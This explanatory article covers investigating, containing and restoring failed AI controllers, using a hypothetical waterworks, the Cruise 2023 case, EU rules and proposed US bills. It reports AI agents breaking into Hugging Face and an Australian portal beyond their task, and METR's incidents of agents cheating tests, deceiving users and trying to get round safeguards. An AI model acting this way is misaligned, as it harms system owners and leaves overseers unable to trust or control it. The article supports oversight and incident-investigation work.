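# After an AI Controller Fails: Investigation, Removal of Components and Return to Use

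## What happens when an AI controller fails a trial?

An AI controller is an AI system that acts on equipment, software or people's affairs without a person approving each action. Some run physical equipment such as pumps and valves, while others are software agents that write code, move files or send messages. When a controller fails in a trial or in early use, the people responsible for it have to stop the harm, find out what went wrong, and then repair the system, remove part of it or stop using it. People in transport, medicine and finance have long done this with other kinds of machinery. The practice is new for AI controllers, and much of it dates from incidents at AI laboratories in 2025 and 2026.

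### A waterworks and its four overdoses

Suppose a waterworks tries out an AI controller that sets its chlorine dose. Chlorine kills microbes, and operators want a little to remain free in the water after treatment to protect it in the pipes. Too little chlorine raises the risk of infection, while too much makes the water unpleasant and, at high enough levels, harmful. The right dose changes with the condition of the river water, because dirty water uses up more chlorine than clean water.

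The controller has four parts. A filter removes spikes from the sensor readings and smooths out noise. A learned model (a program based on numbers fitted to past data rather than on rules someone wrote) uses the filtered readings to set the dose. A fixed limit caps the pump's dose, whatever the model's output. A human operator watches the screens and can switch to manual control at any moment, but doesn't approve individual doses.

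In 2,000 hours of running, about twelve weeks, the controller overdoses the water four times. The fixed limit doesn't prevent this because the engineers set it high enough to treat the river's dirtiest water, and when the water is clear, a dose well below the limit is still far too much. Each time, the operator notices and takes over by hand. Nobody falls ill, but the cause is unknown. The filter may have passed on a false reading, or the model may have misjudged a good one. The limit may be too loose to be useful, or the operator may have had so many alarms to check that they got to the important one late.

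The example is invented but close to real work. Operators at small rural plants choose the chlorine dose themselves and often have to estimate it, according to the US National Science Foundation's *Inexpensive monitoring process powered by machine learning could aid in water treatment*. *Leveraging Evolutionary Surrogate-Assisted Prescription in Multi-Objective Chlorination Control Systems* (Monsia, Francon and colleagues, 2025) proposes evolving neural networks as controllers for a research competition on drinking water. The method trains a stand-in model to predict a controller's score, evolves networks against it, and runs the best ones in the competition's test environment to collect new data. Water Online's *Carollo Engineers To Lead Full-Scale Application Of Machine Learning* (2026) describes a project that will test real-time machine learning for wastewater disinfection at full scale,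 with the Los Angeles County Sanitation Districts among the investigators.

### Components and incidents

A component is any part of the whole system that someone can change separately. At the waterworks, the components are the filter, the model, the limit and the operator's task, which the works can change on its own by cutting the number of alarms on the screen. For a software agent, permission to use a particular tool is also a component. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, stress that an agent is more than its model. It also has scaffolding, the code that carries inputs and outputs between the model and its tools, and scaffolding can cause a failure by itself. For example, a coding agent may leave a bug in place because the scaffolding didn't show it all the error messages. A repair therefore needs a more specific diagnosis than "the AI failed".

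An incident is an event in which the system caused harm, nearly caused it, or went beyond what its users had authorised. Official definitions are mostly narrower. The OECD definition, which Ezell and colleagues use, requires actual harm. The OECD uses "hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The European Union's AI Act sets duties for "serious incidents", which *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition, limits to four outcomes: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

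Four overdoses that made nobody ill would be hazards in the OECD's terms, and most likely would not meet the European threshold. A narrow definition makes sense for deciding what a company must report to the state, because a regulator who received every near miss would soon stop reading the reports. But it is a bad guide to what the waterworks should do with its controller, because a fifth overdose may come when the operator is busy elsewhere.

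### What each step leaves open

Containment means taking the first steps to stop further harm, before anyone knows the cause. Here the operator turns the controller off and doses by hand, which takes a minute and commits the works to little. Containment can also be partial. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early response plan for developers of advanced AI models, lists several measures short of switching a model off: blocking particular users, capping the number of outputs per hour, removing features, and forbidding high-stakes uses.

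After containment come steps that differ a great deal in what it takes to reverse them.

| Step | At the waterworks | What it takes to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback: putting an earlier version back into use | Last month's dose model goes back on the pump | Loading the newer version again, if somebody kept it |
| Withdrawal: taking a system out of use, whether or not anyone keeps it | Operators dose by hand and the controller stands idle | Switching it on again, if a working copy and its sensors are still there |
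| Decommissioning: permanent, planned retirement of a system or component, including its data, records and dependent processes | The works removes the controller, archives its logs and rewrites the shift instructions | Rebuilding from the archive, slowly and at a cost |
| Deletion: destroying a model's weights or data so that nobody can run it again | Engineers wipe every copy of the dose model | Nothing brings it back |

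Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it behaves. Once they are deleted, an investigator can no longer feed the old readings through the old model to see what dose comes out. Training again on the same data will usually produce somewhat different weights, because training involves chance, and the new model may not have the old one's fault.

Rollback helps only if the fault is newer than the version being restored, and in a first trial there may be no earlier version that ever worked. The works can reverse a withdrawal in an afternoon if it has a copy on disc, but without one withdrawal amounts to deletion, even if nobody intended that. O'Brien and colleagues put full removal from the market and destruction of the model into a single category, "model shutdown". The two are equivalent for stopping harm, but destruction leaves no model to examine later or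 to put back if the wrong component was blamed.

In the AI Act's definitions, as the European Commission gives them, "withdrawal" means keeping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Taking a system out of service once users have it is a "recall". A waterworks that withdraws its controller, in the ordinary sense, has therefore done something closer to a recall under the Act.

### Five decisions, in order

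Someone has to contain the failure, preserve the evidence, investigate, choose a remedy and decide whether to return the controller to service. The person or group responsible changes during this process.

Whoever can most directly shut off the controller should contain the failure. At the waterworks, that is the operator on shift, who should not have to call a manager first. Where a model runs on its developer's own servers, the developer may be the only party able to restrict it. O'Brien and colleagues limited their plan to such models because restrictions are largely unenforceable once a developer has released the weights to the public.

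Preserving evidence has to come before any repair, because well-meant repairs cause most of the loss of evidence at this stage. An engineer who fixes the filter the same evening, for example, overwrites the version that failed. The works and the developer usually share the task, since the works holds the sensor logs and shift notes while the developer holds the weights and training records. *Article 73* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's edition, requires a provider (roughly, the developer) to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that may affect later evaluation of the causes.

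The developer usually carries out the investigation. The same article obliges the provider to investigate without delay after reporting a serious incident, and to include a risk assessment and corrective action. The report is due within 15 days of the provider or the user organisation learning of the incident, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. Outsiders mostly take part only if the developer invites them. When researchers from two nonprofits examined how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI set the terms and the scope, as The Indian Express reported in *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. One of the nonprofits, METR, tests what AI agents can do and how far developers can control them. METR thinks a full investigation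 could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, though a narrower one could give the public the basic facts sooner. Containment has to hold throughout the investigation, so the waterworks should expect to dose by hand for a long time.

The remedy depends largely on which component is at fault. Only the developer can retrain the model, but the works can lower the limit or change the operator's task without outside help. *Article 20*, also in the European Commission's edition, requires a provider whose high-risk system doesn't conform to the Act to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it "as appropriate", so the choice is initially the provider's. This duty doesn't apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a site that tracks the Act, it starts on 2 December 2027 for the group of high-risk uses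 that includes critical infrastructure. A chlorine controller would probably belong to that group. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* guidance covers AI safety components in the water supply and gives an AI pressure sensor for drinking water as one example, but it doesn't mention chlorine dosing.

If the remedy is costly or the public is at risk, the decision tends to pass to an oversight body, meaning any group entitled to review the failure and decide or recommend what to do next. It may be a committee of the company's board, a regulator, a safety board or a parliament.

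The decision to return the controller to service is separate from the choice of remedy, because a sensible repair can still be unproven. The organisation that runs the system usually makes this decision, through its management or a board committee, and a regulator also takes part if the trial needed a permit.

The order of the steps can change. For example, if the investigators find that the filter caused the failure, and three other waterworks use the same filter, the process returns to containment.

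### Why a trial is different from full operation

A trial limits exposure because the waterworks can run the controller on one treatment line, for a set number of hours, with an operator whose main job is to watch it. European law also limits how long developers can test high-risk systems outside the laboratory. *Article 60*, as artificialintelligenceact.eu presents it, allows such a test to last no longer than its objectives require, and at most six months, with a possible extension of six more.

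People can also fix the stopping criteria in advance. If the waterworks had written down that two overdoses in any 1,000 hours would end the trial, nobody would need to argue about whether four in 2,000 is a lot when the works has spent its budget and the developer wants a customer. The European rules partly address this. The developer must submit a testing plan that covers objectives, methods, scope and monitoring, and the authority must approve it before testing starts, although 30 days of silence counts as approval unless national law rules that out. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60*, a law firm's copy of the same provision, requires the developer to respond to a serious incident by reducing the danger at once or suspending the test until it has done so. Otherwise, the developer must end the test. It must also have a procedure ready for prompt recall. The regulator can also suspend or end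 the test on its own authority, under a later article of the Act that Mishcon de Reya reproduces.

Returning to manual dosing is easier during a trial, when the operators still know how to set the dose by hand and the equipment for it is still in place. After five years of automatic dosing, the operators may have lost the skill and the equipment may be gone. O'Brien and colleagues saw the same difficulty with AI models that many businesses build on. They advise developers to define fallback options before any incident, because a model is harder to restrict once customers depend on it. Operators who estimate the dose also sometimes get it wrong, so four overdoses in 2,000 hours are hard to interpret without a count of the operators' overdoses in the 2,000 hours before.

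For these reasons, withdrawing a controller during a trial causes little disruption, and a works in doubt should lean towards doing so. The advantages of a trial have limits, though. Twelve weeks of running may miss the spring floods altogether, and a failure that occurs once in 20,000 hours will probably not appear in 2,000. Exposure also stays limited only if the test's containment holds, and the Hugging Face break-in began inside an internal evaluation that OpenAI believed it had sealed off.

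### How often this happens

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, provides the best-documented count of such failures among AI agents. It records 44 incidents in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the assessment.

Of the 44 cases in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 18 came from METR's own capability tests, chosen as the most interesting of more than 100 solutions that METR judged to be cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, and METR believes most of these happened during real use. Companies shared the last two anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. In 25 cases the agent both overstepped its task and did something deceptive, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. None of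 the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case if someone had applied it.

We cannot tell from these 44 cases how often such incidents happen. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards (the documents that accompany a new model), which probably reflects how much Anthropic publishes more than how its models compare with others. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose. The count also covers only agents that went against what their users wanted, so it would exclude a controller that overdoses the water because of a bad sensor reading.

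A much larger figure appeared in late September 2026, when News' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026) relayed a report by the news site Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of episodes, including failed attempts to get round safeguards. Most had caused no known real-world harm. Some came from tests in which the companies were trying to make the models misbehave, which METR had excluded, so comparing the two numbers cannot show whether incidents have increased. Three days later, METR's president, Chris Painter, testified at a US Senate subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) called it critical that policymakers have reliable information about what AI systems have actually done.

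No company can take tens of thousands of episodes through all five decisions with equal care. According to The Decoder, METR proposes that developers log every incident systematically and investigate only the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing those investigations.

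## Who should investigate, and with what powers?

Four kinds of investigator could examine a failure: the developer's own team, outsiders the developer invites, a regulator, or a standing national safety board modelled on the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air crashes and other serious transport accidents. An independent researcher can lead an investigation only with permission to read the logs, question the engineers and run the model.

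| Investigator | Independence | Access | Speed | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | None | Everything the developer holds, little of what the user holds | Hours to days | An employer's authority over its staff |
| Outsiders the developer invites | Partial, since the developer usually sets the terms | Whatever the developer agrees to show | Weeks to months | None |
| Regulator | Independent of the developer, though it may have approved the system | What the law or a permit obliges the developer to hand over | Can halt a permitted system in a day, but fines may take a year | Permits, fines, legal demands for documents |
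| Standing safety board | Strongest | Broad, with the developer's engineers as helpers | First facts in about a month, the cause in one to two years | Subpoenas, but no power to order a repair |

The developer's engineers are the natural people to start investigating the four chlorine overdoses, because they know how the filter works and can open the logs the same day. They also have a stake in the answer. If the filter is at fault, their employer pays for a repair and may lose a customer, but if a slow operator is at fault, it pays nothing. Even honest engineers who expect to find a slow operator will read the shift notes first, and may stop there.

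Between 1999 and 2015, the British Post Office prosecuted some 700 people who ran local branches, based on shortfalls in the accounts produced by its computer system, Horizon. The Post Office investigated the cases itself and vouched for the software. In 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon could create shortfalls where no money was missing. In 2021 the Court of Appeal cleared 39 people in a single judgment, some of whom had already served prison sentences.

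Outside investigators are less likely to make that mistake, but they depend on the company that invites them. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) points out that AI companies control the scope, terms and time frames of such work. OpenAI controlled all three when METR and Redwood Research looked into the Hugging Face break-in.

### What a company's board can do

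A committee of the company's board has more authority than an invited outsider. Directors can order staff to hand over logs, hire their own investigator and overrule managers who want the system back in use. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can also delay a model's release until the company has dealt with the committee's safety concerns. OpenAI gave it this power in September 2024, when it re-formed the committee without its chief executive, Sam Altman, who had been an original member. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the National Security Agency, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

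The committee gained some protection in October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware included it in their terms for accepting OpenAI's restructuring. Its chair sits on the board of the nonprofit foundation that controls the business. He is not a member of the business's own board, but he may attend its meetings as an observer.

The committee has clear limits as an investigator. Its members have other jobs and learn about a model largely through briefings from the company's management. They also work in private, and in 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether they had ever halted a release. A veto over releases also doesn't cover failures that happen before release. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, began in an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill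 Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026).

More AI companies may soon have such committees. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September 2026 that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. President Trump called it "morally binding". At a Senate hearing the next day, Senator Richard Blumenthal said the pledge was unenforceable because a company could choose to stop being morally bound (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

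An outside auditor is probably most useful before anything fails, when it can check that the company keeps the logs it promised. Finding out why a particular controller failed is a different and much longer job. An auditor will also struggle to insist on unwelcome work when its client can leave the arrangement.

### Cruise, October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The driver fled. The taxi braked, struck the woman and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, after which the car was programmed to pull over out of the traffic. It set off again with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles per hour, before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries.

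Another driver set off the collision, but Cruise's software alone caused the dragging. An inquiry that Cruise later commissioned found that more than 100 of its employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials on 3 October. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with press reports that blamed the robotaxi for the whole accident. They made sure that journalists and officials heard about the other driver, but didn't mention the dragging.

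Cruise and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, disagreed about what the DMV saw that day. Cruise said it had played the whole video. The DMV said that the footage ended when the car first stopped, that nobody from Cruise mentioned any further movement, and that it heard about the dragging from another government agency. The DMV asked for the rest of the video and received it on 13 October. Cruise left the dragging out of its written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for car safety.

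On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a human driver, with immediate effect. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country two days later. In November it recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay still after a similar crash, and its chief executive resigned.

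Cruise then hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to examine how it had dealt with the regulators, and an engineering consultancy, Exponent, to examine the crash itself. The lawyers interviewed 88 people and went through more than 200,000 documents. Their report, published in January 2024, concluded that Cruise had meant to rely on the video to show what had happened, that bad internet connections had probably disrupted the video in three meetings, and that nobody from Cruise had then described the dragging aloud. The lawyers criticised poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. In their view, the evidence they had seen did not establish that anyone had set out to deceive.

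Cruise settled with California's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services, for $112,500 in June 2024. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty in September for incomplete crash reports. In November, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000 in a deal that deferred prosecution.

That admission fits badly with the law firm's conclusion, though it doesn't strictly contradict it, because the lawyers spoke only of the evidence they had reviewed so far. Still, anyone who had read only the inquiry that Cruise paid for would have formed a kinder view of the company than the prosecutors did. But the lawyers had better access than the regulators. They could read the company's internal messages within weeks, while the regulators at first depended on Cruise to tell them what its car had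 done.

The penalties total about $2.1 million, which is very little for a business on which GM had spent more than $10 billion. The suspension did Cruise far more harm, and the DMV could impose it in a day because Cruise needed a permit to operate. GM stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024. Developers of software agents mostly don't need permits, so a regulator couldn't act as quickly against them by suspending one.

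### The Australian portal

The DMV knew that there had been a crash, but a government may not learn of an incident until the company reports it. In June 2026 OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI learned of the breach in August. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company did not notify him until 10 September, when it emailed its findings to a general government inbox, according to a BBC report cited by Johnson.

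OpenAI waited between 10 and 40 days after it knew, depending on the day in August. Until its message arrived, the agency best placed to check the portal's records had no warning from the company to do so. Many organisations overwrite such records after some weeks or months, so if notice comes late, the evidence may be permanently lost, even to an investigator with subpoena power.

A short legal deadline would help. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on frontier AI in the US House of Representatives, would require companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while an earlier draft allowed 15 days. Three of the four triggers in its definition of such an incident do not require harm. If the clock starts when the company learns of the incident, OpenAI would have missed the 72-hour deadline whichever day in August it found out, and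 the 15-day deadline if it found out before 26 August. But a report to Washington would not by itself have informed anyone in Canberra. The first notice should go to the owner of the system that the agents entered, at a monitored address.

### How the NTSB uses the manufacturer

Cruise knew more about its car than anyone else, but it also had the most to lose from an honest account of what the car did. Aircraft makers are in the same position after a crash, and the NTSB has long used their knowledge without giving them control of the investigation.

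The NTSB starts by inviting organisations whose staff, products or operations played a part in the accident to join as "parties". Each party must send technical specialists, and the NTSB doesn't accept lawyers, insurers or anyone who represents people with claims. The specialists work in groups, each led by an NTSB employee, on subjects such as the engines or the crew's performance. They help find and record the facts, must share what they learn with the investigators, and may not release it to the public without the NTSB's consent.

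Once the facts are on file, the parties have a smaller role. They can check the factual reports for errors and submit proposed findings, but NTSB staff write the analysis without them, and the board's five members vote on the probable cause in a public meeting. In 2018 the NTSB removed Tesla as a party to its investigation of a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, because the company had published information about the crash. (Tesla said it had left voluntarily.) A company that is removed loses its access to the investigation but is still subject to the NTSB's subpoenas.

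At the waterworks, such a board would have the developer's engineers help run the old sensor readings through the old model. The waterworks and the filter's maker would each send someone too. It would help that each party had a motive to spot errors that favoured the others, but none of them would have a say in which component the board named.

The NTSB is also independent of the regulators. Congress took it out of the Department of Transportation in 1975 so that it could criticise the department's agencies. Such independence matters for AI controllers too, because a regulator that approved a testing plan, or let 30 days pass without responding to it, has a reason not to find that the plan was bad.

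The NTSB model has weaknesses. Parties to an investigation know that lawsuits will follow, and the research organisation RAND warned in a review around 2000 that this could influence what they contribute. It advised the NTSB to draw more on independent experts. An AI board would find that advice hard to follow, since few people outside the laboratories have worked on the most capable models. Investigations are also slow. The NTSB usually publishes a preliminary report within about 30 days but takes one to two years to name a cause, and by then an AI laboratory may have replaced the model involved more than once. The NTSB can issue urgent recommendations in the meantime. It can't force anyone to follow its recommendations, but by its own count recipients have acted on more than 80 per cent of them.

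### The bills in Congress

The United States has already tried a board for computer incidents, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2022 with members from government and the security industry. The board had no subpoena power, but Microsoft cooperated with its inquiry into a Chinese intrusion into the company's email service. In 2024, the board still found that the intrusion had been preventable.

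In January 2024, senators debated the powers of the Cyber Safety Review Board. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told them subpoenas would help where a company could protect its profits by withholding information. The newspaper also expected conflicts of interest to be hard to avoid, because security specialists move between government and private firms. An AI board would have the same trouble finding members without such conflicts. In January 2025, DHS dismissed all the board's members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. The board had been created under an executive order, and no statute protected its members.

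Senator Ed Markey's Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act, introduced in September 2026, would create a board by statute, modeled closely on the NTSB. The president would appoint five members for five-year terms, with the Senate's consent and no more than three from one party. The board could subpoena witnesses and would employ its own engineers and forensic specialists. According to ExecutiveGov, it would investigate completed attacks, near misses and breakdowns in regulatory oversight, and would have to publish its findings and recommendations.

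Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act on 18 November. It would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that helps defend federal networks. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the board would need a majority vote to open an investigation and would have no power to regulate or enforce. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* adds that it would have to publish its criteria for choosing cases. That requirement is sensible, because nobody can fully investigate tens of thousands of episodes. But neither account mentions a subpoena power, and a board inside CISA would be badly placed to examine CISA's own mistakes, so Markey's design is better for establishing a cause.

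Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, propose legal liability instead of a board. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, to anyone who knowingly runs an AI agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to build in reasonable safeguards, MeriTalk reports. Federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop them.

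A fourth bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would strengthen a regulator. Representative Ted Lieu introduced it in July with a Republican colleague. Companies would report incidents to DHS within 15 days, and DHS could order them to slow or shut down a system, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. However, the bill excludes incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing" and covers only systems that a company offers to others, as Broadband Breakfast notes. The Hugging Face break-in, which prompted the bill, might therefore fall outside it for both reasons.

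Both proposed boards would deal with cyber incidents, and the Hawley-Murphy bill deals with hacking. Neither category fits a controller that puts too much chlorine in the water because of a faulty filter. Some other governments have given investigators broader remits. The Dutch Safety Board, for example, covers most sectors, and in 2021 it reported on security flaws in widely used Citrix software.

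None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. By 1 October, news reports such as Graham's (2026) *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* described the Hawley-Murphy bill as introduced. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection* page records the announcement of the ROOT CAUSE Act but, as of 3 December, no session to amend and vote on it. Bills that have not become law when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to start again.

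The next Congress may be more receptive. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), though the shape of any AI legislation is still unclear. At a House Oversight Committee hearing on 2 December, Democrats promised to investigate AI companies from January (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI rules and can veto any bill Congress passes.

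### Should an inquiry be free of blame?

The proposed boards would leave it to others to decide liability, while Hawley and Murphy treat liability as the main remedy. This difference reflects an old dispute about what makes people tell the truth after an accident.

Suppose an investigator asks the engineer at the waterworks why the fixed limit was so high. The useful answer may be that a manager wanted fewer interruptions during the trial. If the engineer's words can be used in a lawsuit, a lawyer will advise saying as little as possible, and the investigator won't learn the reason. US law reduces this risk in transport by barring the use of NTSB reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) proposed the same rule for that board's reports.

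Aviation also provides some evidence that protecting people from penalties encourages them to report problems. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of unsafe events from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. The Federal Aviation Administration, the regulator, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days, but accidents and crimes don't qualify. NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. Pilots have other reasons to report, including professional habit, so the waiver doesn't fully explain that number.

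But it gives them something in return, and AI companies currently get nothing comparable. Only two of the 44 incidents in METR's collection came from companies that shared them anonymously. Markey's bill includes a voluntary, anonymised scheme for reporting near misses, but ExecutiveGov mentions no protection from penalties for those who use it. Without that protection, the scheme may receive few reports.

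A search for someone to blame can also end too early, with the operator who reached the alarm late. To prevent a fifth overdose, investigators have to find out how many other alarms were sounding and who had decided that one person could handle them.

Hawley replies that companies take care when carelessness costs them money. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that he wants AI developers to face the same product-liability rules as other manufacturers. At the hearing on 30 September, he predicted that companies would pay more attention to how they develop and train their agents if they knew they would be liable. A safety board can explain an overdose very well without giving the next developer any financial reason to test its filter before a failure. People who suffer harm also have a claim to compensation, which a board's recommendations don't satisfy.

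Current law leaves a gap because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires specific intent to get into a computer without authorisation, and in many of the 2026 cases nobody had asked the agent to break in, as Johnson explains. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, told the House committee that such incidents still trace back to human decisions, since people designed the sandboxes (sealed-off test environments), issued the credentials and supervised the runs. He wants the law to require reasonable care in those choices, and Congress to use existing laws before it writes new ones. He is right to look for responsibility in those decisions, but it is much less certain that existing criminal law covers a careless test when no one intended a break-in.

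The two aims conflict less than the debate suggests, because the NTSB's protection is narrow. Courts can't use the board's report in a damages suit, but litigants can use the facts its investigators recorded and question the manufacturer's staff. If the attorney general concludes that an accident may have been an intentional crime, the FBI takes the lead. The NTSB still gets answers to its questions, even though families sue airlines and aircraft makers after most major crashes.

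The wording of the new bills matters for the same reason. Infosecurity Magazine describes a ROOT CAUSE board whose reviews would not assign liability, which leaves the courts free to do so. ExecutiveGov writes that no one would face liability based on the board's findings, which sounds closer to immunity. The first version is worth having, but the second would give a company a reason to welcome an investigation as a way to avoid trial.

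NHTSA and the prosecutors punished Cruise for incomplete and false reports. Penalties of this kind are the least likely to do damage, because they give nobody a reason to keep quiet. A safety board can therefore protect what witnesses say about their mistakes while the law punishes them for hiding or destroying evidence.

AI controllers also slightly change the balance between protecting witnesses and compelling evidence. After an air crash, investigators may depend on what a tired pilot remembers. After an AI failure, much of the evidence is in logs, weights and transcripts (the records of what an agent read, reasoned and did), and promising leniency to witnesses does not make this evidence more reliable. An investigator needs a subpoena and a fast preservation order to secure it. Candid testimony matters for the human decisions around the system, such as why someone lowered a safeguard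 for a test or set the chlorine limit where it was. The case for protecting witnesses is strongest for that testimony, and it does not justify a company withholding its records.

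## What must be saved before anything is switched off or changed?

After the fourth overdose, the operator is dosing by hand and the water is safe. The manager wants to switch the controller off, and the developer's engineer wants to adjust the filter before the night shift. Either step could destroy evidence, because an investigator needs the controller as it was when it overdosed the water.

Adjusting the filter is obviously dangerous, but switching the machine off is also risky because some evidence exists only while it runs. For example, the filter smooths each reading by combining it with earlier ones, which it may hold only in memory that is erased when the power goes off. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, rank the evidence in an AI system by how quickly it disappears. The state of the running program and the text in the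 model's context disappear first, followed by logs and then the document stores that the system searches. Weights and training records last longest. Of the evidence they can reach, investigators should first save what will disappear soonest.

### Cutting the controller off from the world

Taking away the controller's ability to act while leaving the rest of it alone satisfies both the manager and the investigator. At the waterworks, someone disconnects the controller's output from the pump. The controller keeps running and calculating doses, but they no longer reach the pump. An engineer then copies its memory and disc before turning it off. The copying should start within minutes, because a running controller may overwrite its oldest logs and some systems keep learning from new data.

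For a software agent, the equivalent is to cancel its passwords and keys, block its network connection and pause it. Most agents run on virtual machines, which an engineer can freeze and copy in full, including their memory.

Sometimes there is no time to save anything first. If an agent is in the middle of breaking into a hospital's computers, the person on duty should stop it by the fastest means available and accept the loss of whatever was in memory. That loss is much smaller if the logs were already going to a separate machine that the agent couldn't write to. If containment requires changing the system, such as lowering a dose limit, the engineer should keep the old version and record what changed and when.

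If the works rents the model over the internet, it may not have a copy to save. The developer can update or retire the model without notice, and the version that failed may be gone by the next morning. Dehghantanha and Homayoun found no standard procedure for outsiders to get evidence from a developer or confirm which version was running on a given day. So the works should ask the developer in writing, on the day of the failure, to freeze the version that failed.

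### The list of records

Ezell and colleagues sort the evidence into three classes.

| Class | For a software agent | At the waterworks | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Instructions, pages and files the model read, its written reasoning, its actions, timestamps | Raw readings, filtered readings, the model's doses, doses after the limit | Where a good value turned into a bad one |
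| System documentation and access | Weights, exact version, settings, random seed, scaffolding code, list of recent changes | The dose model's weights, filter settings, the fixed limit, software versions | Whether a recent change brought the fault in, and whether the fault recurs on replay |
| Tool information | Each tool's version and permissions, its state before and after use, its errors | Pump and sensor types, calibration records, fault codes | Whether equipment supplied bad data or failed to carry out a correct command |

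The logs need to record each component's output separately. Suppose the raw sensor reading shows plenty of chlorine in the water, the filtered reading shows almost none, and the model responds to the filtered reading with a large dose. An investigator with all three numbers can see that the filter is at fault. If the system recorded only the final dose, the investigator could not tell whether the filter or the model had failed.

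Timestamps from the sensor, the controller and the pump may come from separate clocks, and a two-minute difference between those clocks can make it look as though the dose rose before the reading fell. Somebody should compare the clocks before anyone resets them.

The three classes were designed around the agent, so they include little about the person watching it. The waterworks should also save records of which alarms sounded and in what order, what was on the screen, when the operator took over, and how many people were on shift. Without these records, an investigator can't tell whether the operator was slow or overloaded. Some of the records will be on paper, and the shift notes are worth photographing before anyone tidies them.

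It is also worth saving more of the surrounding software than seems necessary, because old weights are useless if nobody can run them. Running them may require particular versions of the operating system, the numerical library and the code that prepares the inputs. The simplest way to test a copy is to start it on another machine before anyone alters the original.

### Why a perfect copy may behave differently

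Suppose investigators have a complete copy of a software agent that deleted a customer's files. They give it the same instruction, and this time it asks for permission first. There may be nothing wrong with the copy. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software usually picks one by a random draw. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that one different token early in a task can lead to a different search, then a different file, and eventually a different action.

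The draw comes from a program that produces a fixed sequence of numbers from a starting number called the seed, so it isn't truly random. The seed is on the list because the model produces the same output every time if the weights, input, settings, position in that sequence and arithmetic are all the same.

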